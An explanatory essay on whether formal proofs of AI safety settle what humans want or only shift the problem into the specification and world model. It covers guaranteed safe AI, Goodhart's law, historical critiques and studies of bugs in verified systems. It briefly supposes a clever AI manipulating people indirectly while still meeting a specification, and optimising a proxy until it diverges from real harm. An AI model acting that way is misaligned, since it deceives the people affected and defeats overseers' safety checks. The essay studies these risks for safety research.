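# Does formal verification solve the problem of specifying what humans want, or only move it?

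## What a formal proof of safety shows and what it assumes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification, usually with a computer checking every step of the proof. Engineers have long used it on microchips, aircraft controllers and the cores of operating systems. In recent years, some AI researchers have proposed using it on advanced AI, so that people would have a proof that a system is safe and not just a record of the tests it has passed. Such a proof requires a mathematical definition of "safe". People who agree that such proofs are possible still disagree about how much of the safety problem the proofs would solve.

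### Proofs about programs

A formal specification (φ) is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) shows why the precision matters with a request to remove the duplicates from a list of integers. On one reading, the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number kept. On another, it becomes 1, 3, 4, because 2 occurred twice and both copies are removed. The English request allows both readings, and a language model typically writes code for the first without comment. Writing the request as a formula requires choosing one. For example, "the output contains exactly those numbers that occur once in the input" is true of a program that follows the second reading and false of one that follows the first.

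Lahiri compares three ways to check a program against φ once φ exists. Tests cover finitely many inputs. Runtime checks cover every actual run, but catch an error only when something triggers it. A proof covers all possible inputs, and an example helps show how.

Sorting is a common first example in this field. *Djinnlang* (2026), which presents a programming language built around specifications, uses it, as does *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the textbook Software Foundations. The chapter's program removes the first number from a list, sorts the rest, and inserts the removed number where it belongs. The proof that the output is always in order needs two facts. The empty list is in order, and inserting a number in its proper place in an ordered list leaves the list ordered. These facts show, without anyone running the program, that every list of length one comes out in order, then every list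 of length two, and so on for every length.

Now suppose φ required only that the output be in order. The program above would satisfy it, but so would a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list, since the empty list is in order by the textbook's definition. The proof is correct and takes one line. This is vacuous satisfaction, which means that the program meets the specification in a trivial and useless way.

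Other wrong programs also meet this incomplete specification. Lecture notes from Northeastern University give a function that keeps the first element of the list and throws away the rest. The lecture notes *CSE 127* point out that, for a list of four numbers, the fixed answer 0, 1, 2, 3 would always pass. Also requiring the output to be as long as the input would not rule out this answer, because it already has the right length.

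The repair that works is to require that the output also be a permutation of the input, meaning the same numbers, each occurring as many times as before:

$$\text{for every list } x:\quad f(x) \text{ is in order, and } f(x) \text{ is a permutation of } x.$$

The program that always returns the empty list now fails on every input but the empty one. A list of whole numbers has only one permutation in ascending order, so φ determines the answer completely. But φ doesn't limit how long the program may take. A program that tried one arrangement after another until it found an ordered one would satisfy φ, even though twenty different numbers have about 2.4 billion billion arrangements. The textbook discusses time and memory, but its proofs don't cover them.

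Obvious holes in specifications also occur outside textbooks. Lahiri describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote for a program returning the elements two lists have in common. It required that everything in the output appear in both lists and that nothing appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but an automated check found that the empty list satisfies it, whatever the two inputs are. Changing an "if" to an "if and only if" fixed it.

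### Verification and validation

Engineers have separate words for the two checks that gave different results in the sorting example. Verification shows that a system meets its specification, and validation shows that meeting the specification gives people what they wanted. NASA's guidance for systems engineers ties validation to whether the product will do what the customer intended in the environment where the customer will use it. The software engineer Barry Boehm gave the best-known version of the distinction in 1984, saying that verification is about building the product right and validation is about building the right product. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats his version.

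Validation can happen at two stages. In a talk to systems engineers, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) distinguished validating the requirements, which means checking that they properly represent what the customer needs, from validating the product, which means checking that it satisfies those needs when representative operators use it in a representative setting. The first can be done on paper before anything is built, while the second needs a working product and a place to try it out.

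It is possible to be exact about what a match between φ and intent would be. Call the intent $W$: what the people concerned actually want, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) treats an informal request as the set of behaviours the user has in mind, and a formula as the set of behaviours it admits. The formula is too loose if it admits something outside the first set, and too strict if it shuts out something inside it. "The output is in order" is too loose. It admits every correct answer and a great many wrong ones. A formula is right when the two sets coincide. (The technical words for this are a trap. Lahiri calls a specification "sound" when it rejects nothing correct, while *Contrapuntal Languages* uses "sound" for a specification that admits nothing unintended.)

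A computer can often help compare one formula with another. In the sorting chapter, for instance, students prove that different definitions of "in order" agree. No program can automatically compare a formula with $W$, because only the user knows $W$. Lahiri reaches the same conclusion and treats this limit as the central bottleneck in making AI-written code reliable.

Verification is still a considerable achievement. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells formal verification, cite seL4 in *The proof is in the spec*. seL4 is an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code, and a machine-checked proof that took experts years shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires on every input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security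 properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The exact content of those proofs is a good guide to reading any proof. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that each of 239 test programs exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. But the proofs concern a mathematical model of a particular kind of processor running Linux, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory. They also don't show that the software does what its users want, and the libraries may still have other bugs.

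According to Tolmach and Klaus, a proof checker cannot determine whether the model accurately represents the real system or whether the specification captures what people want. Both questions are harder to answer when the system is an AI that acts in the world.

### Outputs and outcomes

The discussion so far has been about outputs. A proof that a program's output is in order needs only the program and the rules of the machine that runs it. The proof assumes that the machine follows those rules, which is usually reasonable because manufacturers build processors to do so.

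Much of what people fear from AI concerns outcomes rather than outputs. A proof that a DNA synthesiser never produces any sequence on a fixed list only has to cover the machine. Proving that it never produces anything that makes people ill also requires knowing what happens afterwards in human bodies, which can't be determined from the machine's code. Even a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe.

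*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes this point in general terms. Without a mathematical description of the environment, which the paper calls a world model, one can verify claims that relate inputs to outputs, but not claims that relate inputs to outcomes. The world model has to predict what would happen if the AI took a given action, but only in enough detail to express whatever φ is about.

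### The definition of guaranteed safe AI

The same paper, whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. A safety specification defines which effects of an AI system are acceptable, but need not settle what would be best. The formal definition starts with a set $A$ of actions, a set $S$ of possible world states and a set $O$ of observations the AI can make. It then has four parts.

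1. A policy $\pi : (O \times A)^* \times O \to \Delta(A)$. Given everything the AI has observed and done so far, the policy returns a probability for each possible next action. This is the AI as seen from outside.
2. A world model $m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$. Given the state of the world and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what the AI observes next and what state the world moves to.
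3. A specification $\varphi : \Pi \times M \to [0,1]$, where $\Pi$ is the set of all policies and $M$ the set of all world models. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each policy in each world model.
4. A verifier $V_\varphi : \Pi \times M \to \mathcal{P}([0,1])$, an algorithm that computes or estimates that number. It may return a range instead of a single value.

The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's answer for $\pi$ and $m$ lies inside some permitted set.

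Suppose $\pi$ controls a delivery robot, and let φ be the probability that the robot injures nobody in a year, in the worst case that $m$ allows. Let the permitted set be everything from 0.9999 to 1. If the verifier returns the range from 0.99995 to 1, the guarantee holds. If it returns the range from 0.98 to 1, the range is too wide to give a guarantee, even though the robot may be perfectly safe.

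In the definition, $m$ returns a *set* of distributions. This matters because some uncertainty, unlike the chance of rain, comes without probabilities (economists call it Knightian uncertainty). The modeller can then list several possibilities without ranking them and require φ to hold under each. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human beings in particular this way, since an accurate model of a person that is also easy to inspect seems too much to hope for.

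The ceiling at 1 also matters. A reward function, the usual way to give a learning system its goal, may have no upper limit, so the system can always have a reason to seek more reward. Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that the pressure to optimise can end.

The definition also does not depend on how the AI was built. If the verifier can establish the bound, it holds even for a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

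### What the guarantee is relative to

The proof guarantees that if the world behaves in one of the ways that $m$ allows, this policy scores within the permitted range on φ. The guarantee therefore depends on that condition about the world and on the choice of φ. Someone also has to choose the permitted range, which means deciding how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally decide this through collective deliberation.

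They give a simple way to discount a proof for a faulty world model. If the proof covers $n$ steps and the model has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, one should expect the policy to satisfy φ in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 90 per cent if $\varepsilon$ is one in ten thousand, and about 37 per cent if it is one in a thousand.

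How small $\varepsilon$ can be depends on where the model comes from. Engineers write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings are known or controllable. For a system that deals with the whole economy, writing a model by hand may be hopeless, and the alternatives are to learn one from data or to have AI write one for experts to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues answer doubters by arguing that any approach to AI safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least lets people examine those beliefs.

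The formula has no term for an error in φ. If φ leaves out something people care about, that thing can go badly even when the model is perfectly accurate and the guarantee holds in full. Dalrymple and colleagues do allow for several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, when nobody is sure which one is right.

### Outer alignment and Goodhart's law

Getting the specification right closely resembles outer alignment, the AI safety problem of giving an AI an objective that matches what its designers want. A separate problem is that an AI trained on the right objective may learn to pursue something else. A safety specification is not quite an objective, since it only has to define what is acceptable. Much of the dispute is about whether that makes it much easier to write.

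Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. For example, the number of complaints about a product may be a fair sign of how much harm it does, until the company tries to reduce complaints and finds that hiding the complaint form works best. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the law to their own proposal. A stand-in for "harm" may agree with human judgement in ordinary situations but diverge from it under optimisation, so the specification for a system that plans or optimises well may have to be highly accurate. Critics of the proposal start from the same observation and doubt that anyone can write a specification that accurate.

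## The argument that the problem has only moved

The critics' argument is short enough to write out in full:

1. A proof shows that an AI system meets φ in every world that the world model $m$ allows.
2. What people want is $W$.
3. Nothing in the proof bears on whether a system that meets φ would give people $W$.
4. So the question of whether the system will give people $W$ is where it was before.

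The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which an example from the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith makes hard to deny. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) imagined a programmer who wants to factor numbers. The specification requires the program, given a number $C$, to return two numbers $A$ and $B$ whose product is $C$. The programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. If the programmer adds that neither answer may be 1, the program could still return −1 and −14. Smith concluded that a so-called proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are consistent with each other. He wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" and stop using the word "correctness".

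Smith still thought such proofs were useful. People who attempt one have to spell out how they are modelling the problem, and he thought they often find simple bugs, like the one with 1 and 14. The work of proving can therefore bring φ closer to $W$, even though the proof can't show that it has. This doesn't refute premise 3, which is about the finished proof.

### A strong and a weak version

"Where it was before" can mean two things. The weak version of the argument concludes that a question about $W$ remains, though a different and perhaps smaller one. Before the proof, people had to ask whether this system would give them what they want. Afterwards, they have to ask whether meeting φ is enough for that, and whether $m$ is accurate. This version needs only premises 1 to 3. The strong version concludes that the proof made no progress, which also requires the premise that the new questions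 are at least as hard to answer as the old one.

There is some reason to accept the further premise. If φ is to guarantee $W$, every system that meets φ has to be acceptable, including the perverse ones. People often settle for much less. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* describes a customer who asks for a text box on a website without saying, for example, whether to use 1.6 or 1.609 as a conversion factor. The essay argues that if the customer is happy with whatever Claude writes, the request was precise enough. By that standard, only the program the customer received has to be good. This is safe with a helpful programmer, but not with an optimiser that looks for the easiest way to satisfy φ.

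Two engineers argued about the further premise on a mailing list in 2019. Jones (2019), in *Fetzer*, described formal verification as writing two programs and checking that they behave alike, with one counted as correct only because somebody has named it the specification. Crocker (2019), in *Fetzer*, answered that verification replaces a large program, which probably contains many errors, with a smaller specification, which probably contains far fewer. He added that writing the specification exposes ambiguities in what the user asked for. If Crocker is right that the specification is smaller than the program, the strong version fails for ordinary software.

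Probabilities make the comparison more exact. Treat φ as a condition that a system simply meets or fails. Then there are three ways for people not to get $W$, and

$$P(\text{not } W) \;\le\; P(m \text{ is accurate but the system fails } \varphi) + P(m \text{ is inaccurate}) + P(\text{the system meets } \varphi \text{ but people do not get } W).$$

A sound proof reduces the first term to zero and leaves the other two unchanged. In terms of risk, the strong version is therefore right only if the first term was already negligible, or if people who rely on the proof let the other terms grow.

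Mars missions give a rough sense of how much risk verification could remove. Engineers used formal methods to check the computer system that helped to land the Perseverance rover in 2021, but their guarantee covered only the system's design, not the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, flawless software would cut the chance of failure from 50 per cent to about 40, which is well worth having but leaves most of the risk in place.

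Some software experts have thought that coding errors cause few failures. Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, wrote in 1995 that large programs nearly always failed because of poor requirements analysis or poor management, and that the world did not suffer much from the problem his research had set out to solve. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, wrote that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. Neither remark settles the matter for software that people deliberately attack, because attackers look for the kind of coding error that a proof can exclude.

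### Whether the model fits the world

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe it. The system was new, international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. In fact the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals.

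Nobody had proved anything about the Thule system, and Smith argued that a proof would probably not have helped. It would have related the program to the designers' model of the world, which did not include the moon. Computer scientists had a precise theory of how programs relate to models, he said, but no theory of how models relate to the world. Simulation would not have filled the gap either, because engineers build a simulation from the same model.

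The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which have physical effects when a machine runs them. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform is impossible even in theory. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, thought a few lines were enough to refute this. If the specification is trivially true, a one-step proof shows that any program meets it. This shows that such a guarantee is possible, but it also illustrates premise 3, because the same proof would work for a program that only causes harm.

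Fetzer's considered position was milder than his headline claim, and closer to his critics' position than the tone of the dispute suggests. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, posted online in 1990, he held that proofs give relative and inconclusive evidence about how a program will perform, and that they should be one method among several. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, considers the original argument sound only against someone who would give up testing altogether. He points out that physicists also prove theorems about simplified models, and that those models predict eclipses.

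Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs, applied this objection to guaranteed safe AI in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He told advocates that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". They would still have to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He thinks formal verification belongs in any portfolio of safety methods, but he would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what might go wrong and asking directly why each problem would or wouldn't happen.

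His remark was about $m$ and the verifier, but it also applies to φ. Earlier in the talk he set out four levels: the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and physical reality. He called the gap between each level and the next a substantial difficulty for every kind of formal method. The gap between the properties and the specification is the one in premise 3, so he would also have to be convinced that φ captures the right properties.

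Where the difficulty ends up depends partly on how someone writes φ. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, showed this with a program that controls landings at an airport. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, distinguished two specifications for it. One relates the program's inputs to its outputs. For example, it may clear a plane to land only after the previous plane has left the runway. Whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. The other is that the planes land safely, and proving that requires assumptions about the sensors, the radio links, the aircraft and the obedience of the pilots. McCarthy thought that a theory of those things might let people prove that a program meeting the first specification also meets the second. (He named the two after the difference, in the philosophy of language, between ordering someone to do something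 and getting him to do it.)

McCarthy's first specification needs almost no world model, but it is some way from what passengers want. "The planes land safely" is close to what they want, but it needs a theory of pilots. Writing φ about outcomes brings it closer to $W$ but requires more from $m$. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI accept this tradeoff. It can be worthwhile because people can check a claim about pilots or sensors by watching pilots and testing sensors, but they can't find out whether they have left something out of φ by measuring the environment.

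Critics reply that the work required is infeasible for advanced AI. Hatfield-Dodds's example was a proposal to require proof that any DNA a machine makes is safe for humans, which he said would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics have understood advocates to promise a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe answered that φ can set a bound on the risk instead. This makes the demands on $m$ more reasonable, but it doesn't help with premise 3, because a bound on the probability of "harm" still depends on how harm is defined.

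### Whether the specification fits what people want

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) gave the oldest well-known statement of premise 3 in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They mainly argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing its proof, rewording it and using it, and that nobody would do this with the long, dull proofs that programs need. But they also observed that what people require of a program is informal while the program is formal, and that the necessary step from one to the other can't itself be formal. They found this so obvious that they were surprised to learn it was controversial. They said they wouldn't object to verification on that ground alone, since informality did not bother them.

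Their main prediction, that no real program would ever receive the message "VERIFIED", failed. The seL4 kernel and many other programs have since received it, because machines now check the proofs that nobody wants to read. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) concludes that the argument about social processes holds up only against one particular motive for verification, not against its foundations. Leslie Lamport, who had answered the original paper in a *Letter to the Editor*, thought it made excellent observations but targeted the most naive proponents of verification.

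The question that De Millo and colleagues asked about a successful proof has held up better. They asked what the programmer learns when the verifier reports success, and answered that the programmer knows the program is formally correct, but not how dependable or safe it is, or what happens outside the limits within which it works. They also doubted that specifications are small. Computing the payroll of the French national railway required more than 3,000 pay rates, and the specification of a real system was often about as long as the system and changed daily or even hourly. Where that is true, Crocker's argument about replacing a large thing with a small one fails.

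An online exchange from 1990 shows how easily a sensible person can specify the wrong thing. Replying to Fetzer, Ralph Johnson of the University of Illinois discussed the Therac-25, a radiation machine that had killed patients, he believed, by emitting far too much power. He would have put a check in the one routine that turned the power on, so that everyone would know the program could never set a fatal dose. Leveson, who had been an expert witness in two lawsuits over the machine, replied that it had released the correct radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced the amount reaching the patient. On her account, Johnson's check could have worked perfectly and the patients would still have died. She also blamed poor programming, so a formal proof might have saved them, but only if someone had thought to include the filter in the specification.

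Smith doubted that anyone could specify everything. He imagined a company ordering a refrigerator and trying to write a contract so exact that the company would be happy with anything that satisfied it. The contract requires the refrigerator to stay between 3 and 6 degrees, use no more than 200 watts, cost less than $100 to make and have a volume of half a cubic metre. A cool plastic bag might meet these terms, as might a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton or one that flings projectiles when someone opens the door. The contract is also too strict, because a good refrigerator breaches it when the owner unplugs it or runs a toaster inside. People can use such contracts because they read them with common sense, which a proof checker does not have.

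So far $W$ has been fixed, though φ may not match it. Smith also asked whose intent counts. Suppose the people want peace. The President takes that to mean a strong defence, and the Defense Department takes a strong defence to mean nuclear weapons. Further down the chain, a computer company has to recognise six kinds of radar pattern, and a technician has to write a program that tells a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The program may do exactly what the technician intended without serving what the people wanted.

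Sometimes there may be no definite $W$. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, describes writing a specification with a client. The client doesn't know whether the system should allow some behaviour, because they have never thought about that situation. Allowing it would also require the system to permit something else, and the client doesn't know whether that should be allowed either.

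The essay distinguishes verification that is difficult from verification that is merely expensive. Verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, would be expensive, but people know what a compiler should do and have already verified another one. Verifying a web browser would be difficult because nobody has a formal definition of what a browser is. Formal verification's successes have been in compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and the small cores of operating systems, which have clean mathematical descriptions, clear boundaries and users who agree on what they should do. The author thinks these programs are a tiny and unrepresentative niche.

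Galois tested this on the PDF file format, which has a published standard and many working programs that read it. After several years of work on a project for DARPA, the US military's research agency, the company had a formal specification that matched neither what real PDF readers do nor what the team thought they should do. The team could not classify most of the files in a large collection as either good or bad. Every PDF reader tries to repair faulty files, because users blame the reader when a file won't open, and each repairs them a little differently. This is better evidence than most in this debate, because it comes from people who wanted to succeed. But the specification they failed to write was a complete one. The essay also mentions a very simple specification, that a program will never cause a memory error. The programming language Rust enforces this for a great variety of programs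 whose full purpose nobody has formalised. The reply that a partial specification is enough depends on whether safety is more like that property or more like "being a PDF".

The author predicts that when AI makes proofs easy to write, people will verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck: "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." Events since then are consistent with this prediction. Anthropic's no-crash proofs of October 2026 concern a property everybody already wanted and could already write down.

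For AI, much depends on whether safety is formally specifiable, only informally specifiable, or non-specifiable. If it is formally specifiable, someone will eventually write down what safe behaviour is and then find a form of it that a computer can use, so moving the problem into φ puts it where people can solve it. If it is only informally specifiable, people can state what safe behaviour is but can't turn the statement into something a proof tool can use, or can't do so with a practical amount of work, so φ will always be an approximation that people have to judge without a proof. If it is non-specifiable, nobody will ever write it down, and the strong version of the argument is right about safety as a whole, although proofs about single components could still be useful.

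Which of these seems likely to a person tends to depend on what they fear. Someone who fears a single catastrophic act can at least try to define it, but a lower error rate is less useful to someone who fears slow damage from the ordinary behaviour of many systems, none of which does anything a specification would forbid. Manipulation is a hard case for both. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2025 defence by a contributor to the original proposal, asked how anyone would specify that an AI will not exploit human psychology. One suggestion is to forbid any influence on people's minds except what comes from the system achieving its agreed goals, but its critics point out that a clever system could still manipulate people indirectly.

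### The advocates' replies

Advocates can accept premise 3 but dispute how much follows from it. They point out that nearly every approach to AI safety needs a formal objective somewhere, so the difficulty is not unique to formal verification. Training by reward needs a reward function, and a test needs a rule for what counts as passing. The reply works well against Hatfield-Dodds's own alternative, threat modelling, which can leave something out just as φ can. Its list of worries is an informal specification, and judging whether they would happen relies on an informal world model.

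But the reply only compares approaches, and doesn't bring φ closer to $W$. The comparison also isn't quite even, because people can train a system on their ratings of its behaviour. The objective is then formal, but people recognise good behaviour case by case and nobody has to define it in advance. Smith noted that armies rely on the same ability, and that a soldier who murders civilians can't escape a court martial by pointing to his orders. Judging case by case gives no assurance about cases that nobody has seen, which is why advocates of formal verification want a proof.

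People may also mistake a proof for a guarantee, which nobody does with a reward function. De Millo and colleagues warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who think a system can't fail remove safeguards they would otherwise have kept. Their example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. If proofs of AI safety had that effect, the risks from a bad $m$ or a bad φ would grow, and the strong version could come true after all. The practice around seL4 is encouraging. According to Paulson, its developers still test the verified code, partly to confirm that the interface it offers to other programs is the one they intended.

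Another reply is that people can read a written specification and object to it. An objective that a neural network has learnt from ratings is spread over many numbers, so nobody can point to the line they disagree with. With φ on paper, the people in Smith's chain from the public down to the technician would at least have one text to argue about. How much this helps depends on the text. Anyone can understand "no memory errors", but it covers very little of what people want from a program. The Galois essay mentions clients whose specification is a 7,000-page document in semi-structured prose, and clients who have since changed the system and don't mind that it no longer matches the specification. A φ short enough for the public to argue over will tend to leave out a lot, and one that covers most of $W$ may be too long for anyone to contest except in parts.

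The remaining general reply is that explicit assumptions are better than hidden ones. Dalrymple and colleagues defend world models on this ground. McCarthy had made a similar point about programs that interact with the world, arguing that verifying them is a branch of applied mathematics, with whatever philosophical problems every other branch has. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, however, called it "risible" to claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. Another broadly agreed that most of the programme was in its infancy, or would need AI so capable that the plan no longer mattered, but thought the part about securing ordinary software was worth saving.

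The moonrise is a good test of the reply. If the Thule designers had specified only how the program should respond to certain signals, a proof would not have covered what produced those signals. But if φ had been "raise the alarm only if missiles are on their way", any proof would have needed a premise that only missiles produce such echoes. The premise would have been false, and the designers might not have noticed, but it would have been in writing, where an astronomer could have objected to it. A proof checker rejects any step that depends on an unstated assumption, so proving a specification about outcomes requires people to write down their assumptions about the world.

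Formal verification does not force people to write down what they want. A proof fails if it lacks an assumption it needs, but leaving something people care about out of the specification does not make it fail. For example, the proof that Smith's refrigerator stays between 3 and 6 degrees needs premises about insulation and the power supply, but none about projectiles.

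## What was found when proved software and theorems were compared with intentions

If a proof can't reveal what its specification leaves out, people who search proved software for faults should find some. The faults could come from a wrong specification, a false assumption about the software's surroundings (an error in $m$), or the tools that check the proof. Several teams have searched, and where they found faults shows how much of the problem the proofs had moved.

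### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that the service survives when one crashes. The protocols that keep the copies in agreement are hard to program. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems whose protocols had machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while duplicating network packets, interrupting disk writes and producing spurious errors. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months.

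Eleven of the bugs were false assumptions about the systems' surroundings, mostly in the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent each other updates by a method that can lose or repeat packets. A repeated packet could overwrite a newer value with an older one. Verdi deleted its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data. Verdi also separated commands with spaces and line breaks but didn't check for them inside a client's command, so a client could insert a second command. Nine of the 11 bugs could make a server crash or hang.

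One of the 11 is hard to classify. A Verdi server ran out of memory when another server, recovering from a crash, was more than 500,000 requests behind. The function that failed came from verified code. Its proof was correct but, like the textbook's sorting proofs, didn't cover memory use.

Three bugs, all in IronFleet, were faults in the tools. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output too early, so it missed the message that the prover had crashed and reported that the program had passed, even if the program asserted something false. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries. Pressing the interrupt key during verification could also produce a report that the files were verified.

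Only two of the bugs were errors in specifications. Chapar's developers had also checked some client programs, including one in which a user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". Anyone who sees the post should be able to see the photo. The check should have failed when the photo was missing, but it tested whether the *post* was missing, just after establishing that the post said "Uploaded". It could never fail, so every system satisfied it.

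The other wrong specification was IronFleet's. If the network duplicates a request to add one to a counter, the counter should still go up by only one. IronFleet's servers handled this correctly, but φ didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to stop the servers removing duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that φ allowed the counter to reach any value after a single operation.

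IronFleet's developers didn't accept that this was a bug. They said they had known about the omission, that it was consistent with the property they had promised as they understood the term, and that the application could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code explaining this. So two groups of experts disagreed about what a specification was supposed to guarantee, even though the field's main terms have published definitions.

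The researchers searched specifically for bugs in the proved protocols and found none. In one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, they have a plausible explanation for the difference. A proved component can violate a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a flaw that lets it through.

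Two out of 16 probably underestimates how often specifications are wrong. Tests find crashes and wrong answers, and neither of the two wrong specifications had caused any. To find them, someone had to compare each specification with their own idea of what it should require.

### A verified compiler under random testing

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) point out in *The HACMS program* that a compiler's specification can be very short, since the translated program only has to behave as the original does. But the specification relies on formal definitions of both languages, which are long and easy to get wrong.

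Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. They translated each program with several compilers and compared the results. If two compilers disagreed, at least one was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof, had silently mistranslated some valid program.

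One program that CompCert mistranslated tests whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The result should be true, but the translated program gave false. This bug and five others like it were in the front end, the part that reads the programmer's code, which the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. They produced no wrong programs, because the next tool rejected the bad instructions. The team also found a few crashes.

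All eight of the bugs that Yang and colleagues traced were false assumptions about something outside the proof. (The PowerPC bugs could also count as errors in φ. If φ requires the translated program to behave like the original, the processor model is part of what "behave" means.)

The proved part did much better. Csmith mainly targets the middle of a compiler, where most of the optimising happens, and it found bugs there in every compiler except CompCert. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a bug that produced wrong code. Partly because of the bug reports, CompCert's main developer had extended the proof to some of the number conversions that had caused trouble.

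### What the seL4 proofs take for granted

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs of the seL4 operating-system kernel rely on. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of low-level code and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct. They also assume that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, and that no other device damages the kernel by writing directly to memory. For virtual memory, the developers worked out by hand which conditions they had to prove, and they ask readers to trust that they found them all.

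The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could pass. This assumption is known to be false because the model leaves out timing, so a program might learn a secret from how long an operation takes. The proof is still valid, but only for the channels in the model.

The developers argue that these assumptions are not a defect, because someone who wants to trust the kernel can examine a short list of specific claims instead of reading many thousands of lines of code. As far as $m$ is concerned, this is a good reply to the strong version of the critics' argument. But the list doesn't cover whether the specification is the one users want. According to Fisher and colleagues, nobody can state concisely what it means for a kernel to be correct. The seL4 team was able to prove further properties that are easier to understand, such as that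 the kernel enforces its access controls.

### Attacks on verified aircraft

Unlike random tests, attackers look for weaknesses on purpose. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme hired professionals to attack a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two people. This Red Team began with six weeks on the original vehicles, with full access to the source code and documents. The team took control of the quadcopter in flight. They broke into the helicopter within an hour, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. According to DARPA, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune.

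Researchers then rebuilt the software. They proved that the quadcopter's code was free of memory errors and would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message. They also proved that any proper message that reached the aircraft would eventually reach the motor controller. The Red Team had another six weeks and couldn't break in.

In the next, harder test, each vehicle's mission computer now ran seL4, which kept the flight-critical software apart from an unverified camera program. The Red Team started with full control of the camera program's side. They destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying but could not disturb the flight. By the end of the project, they had found no exploitable weakness in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft.

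This is the best evidence that a proof can withstand intelligent opponents who know exactly how the system works. But the rules of the contest partly followed the assumptions of the proofs. Researchers assumed that the hardware was correct, and the first test excluded attacks on it. The requirements also did not include preventing radio jamming, which an attacker could always do.

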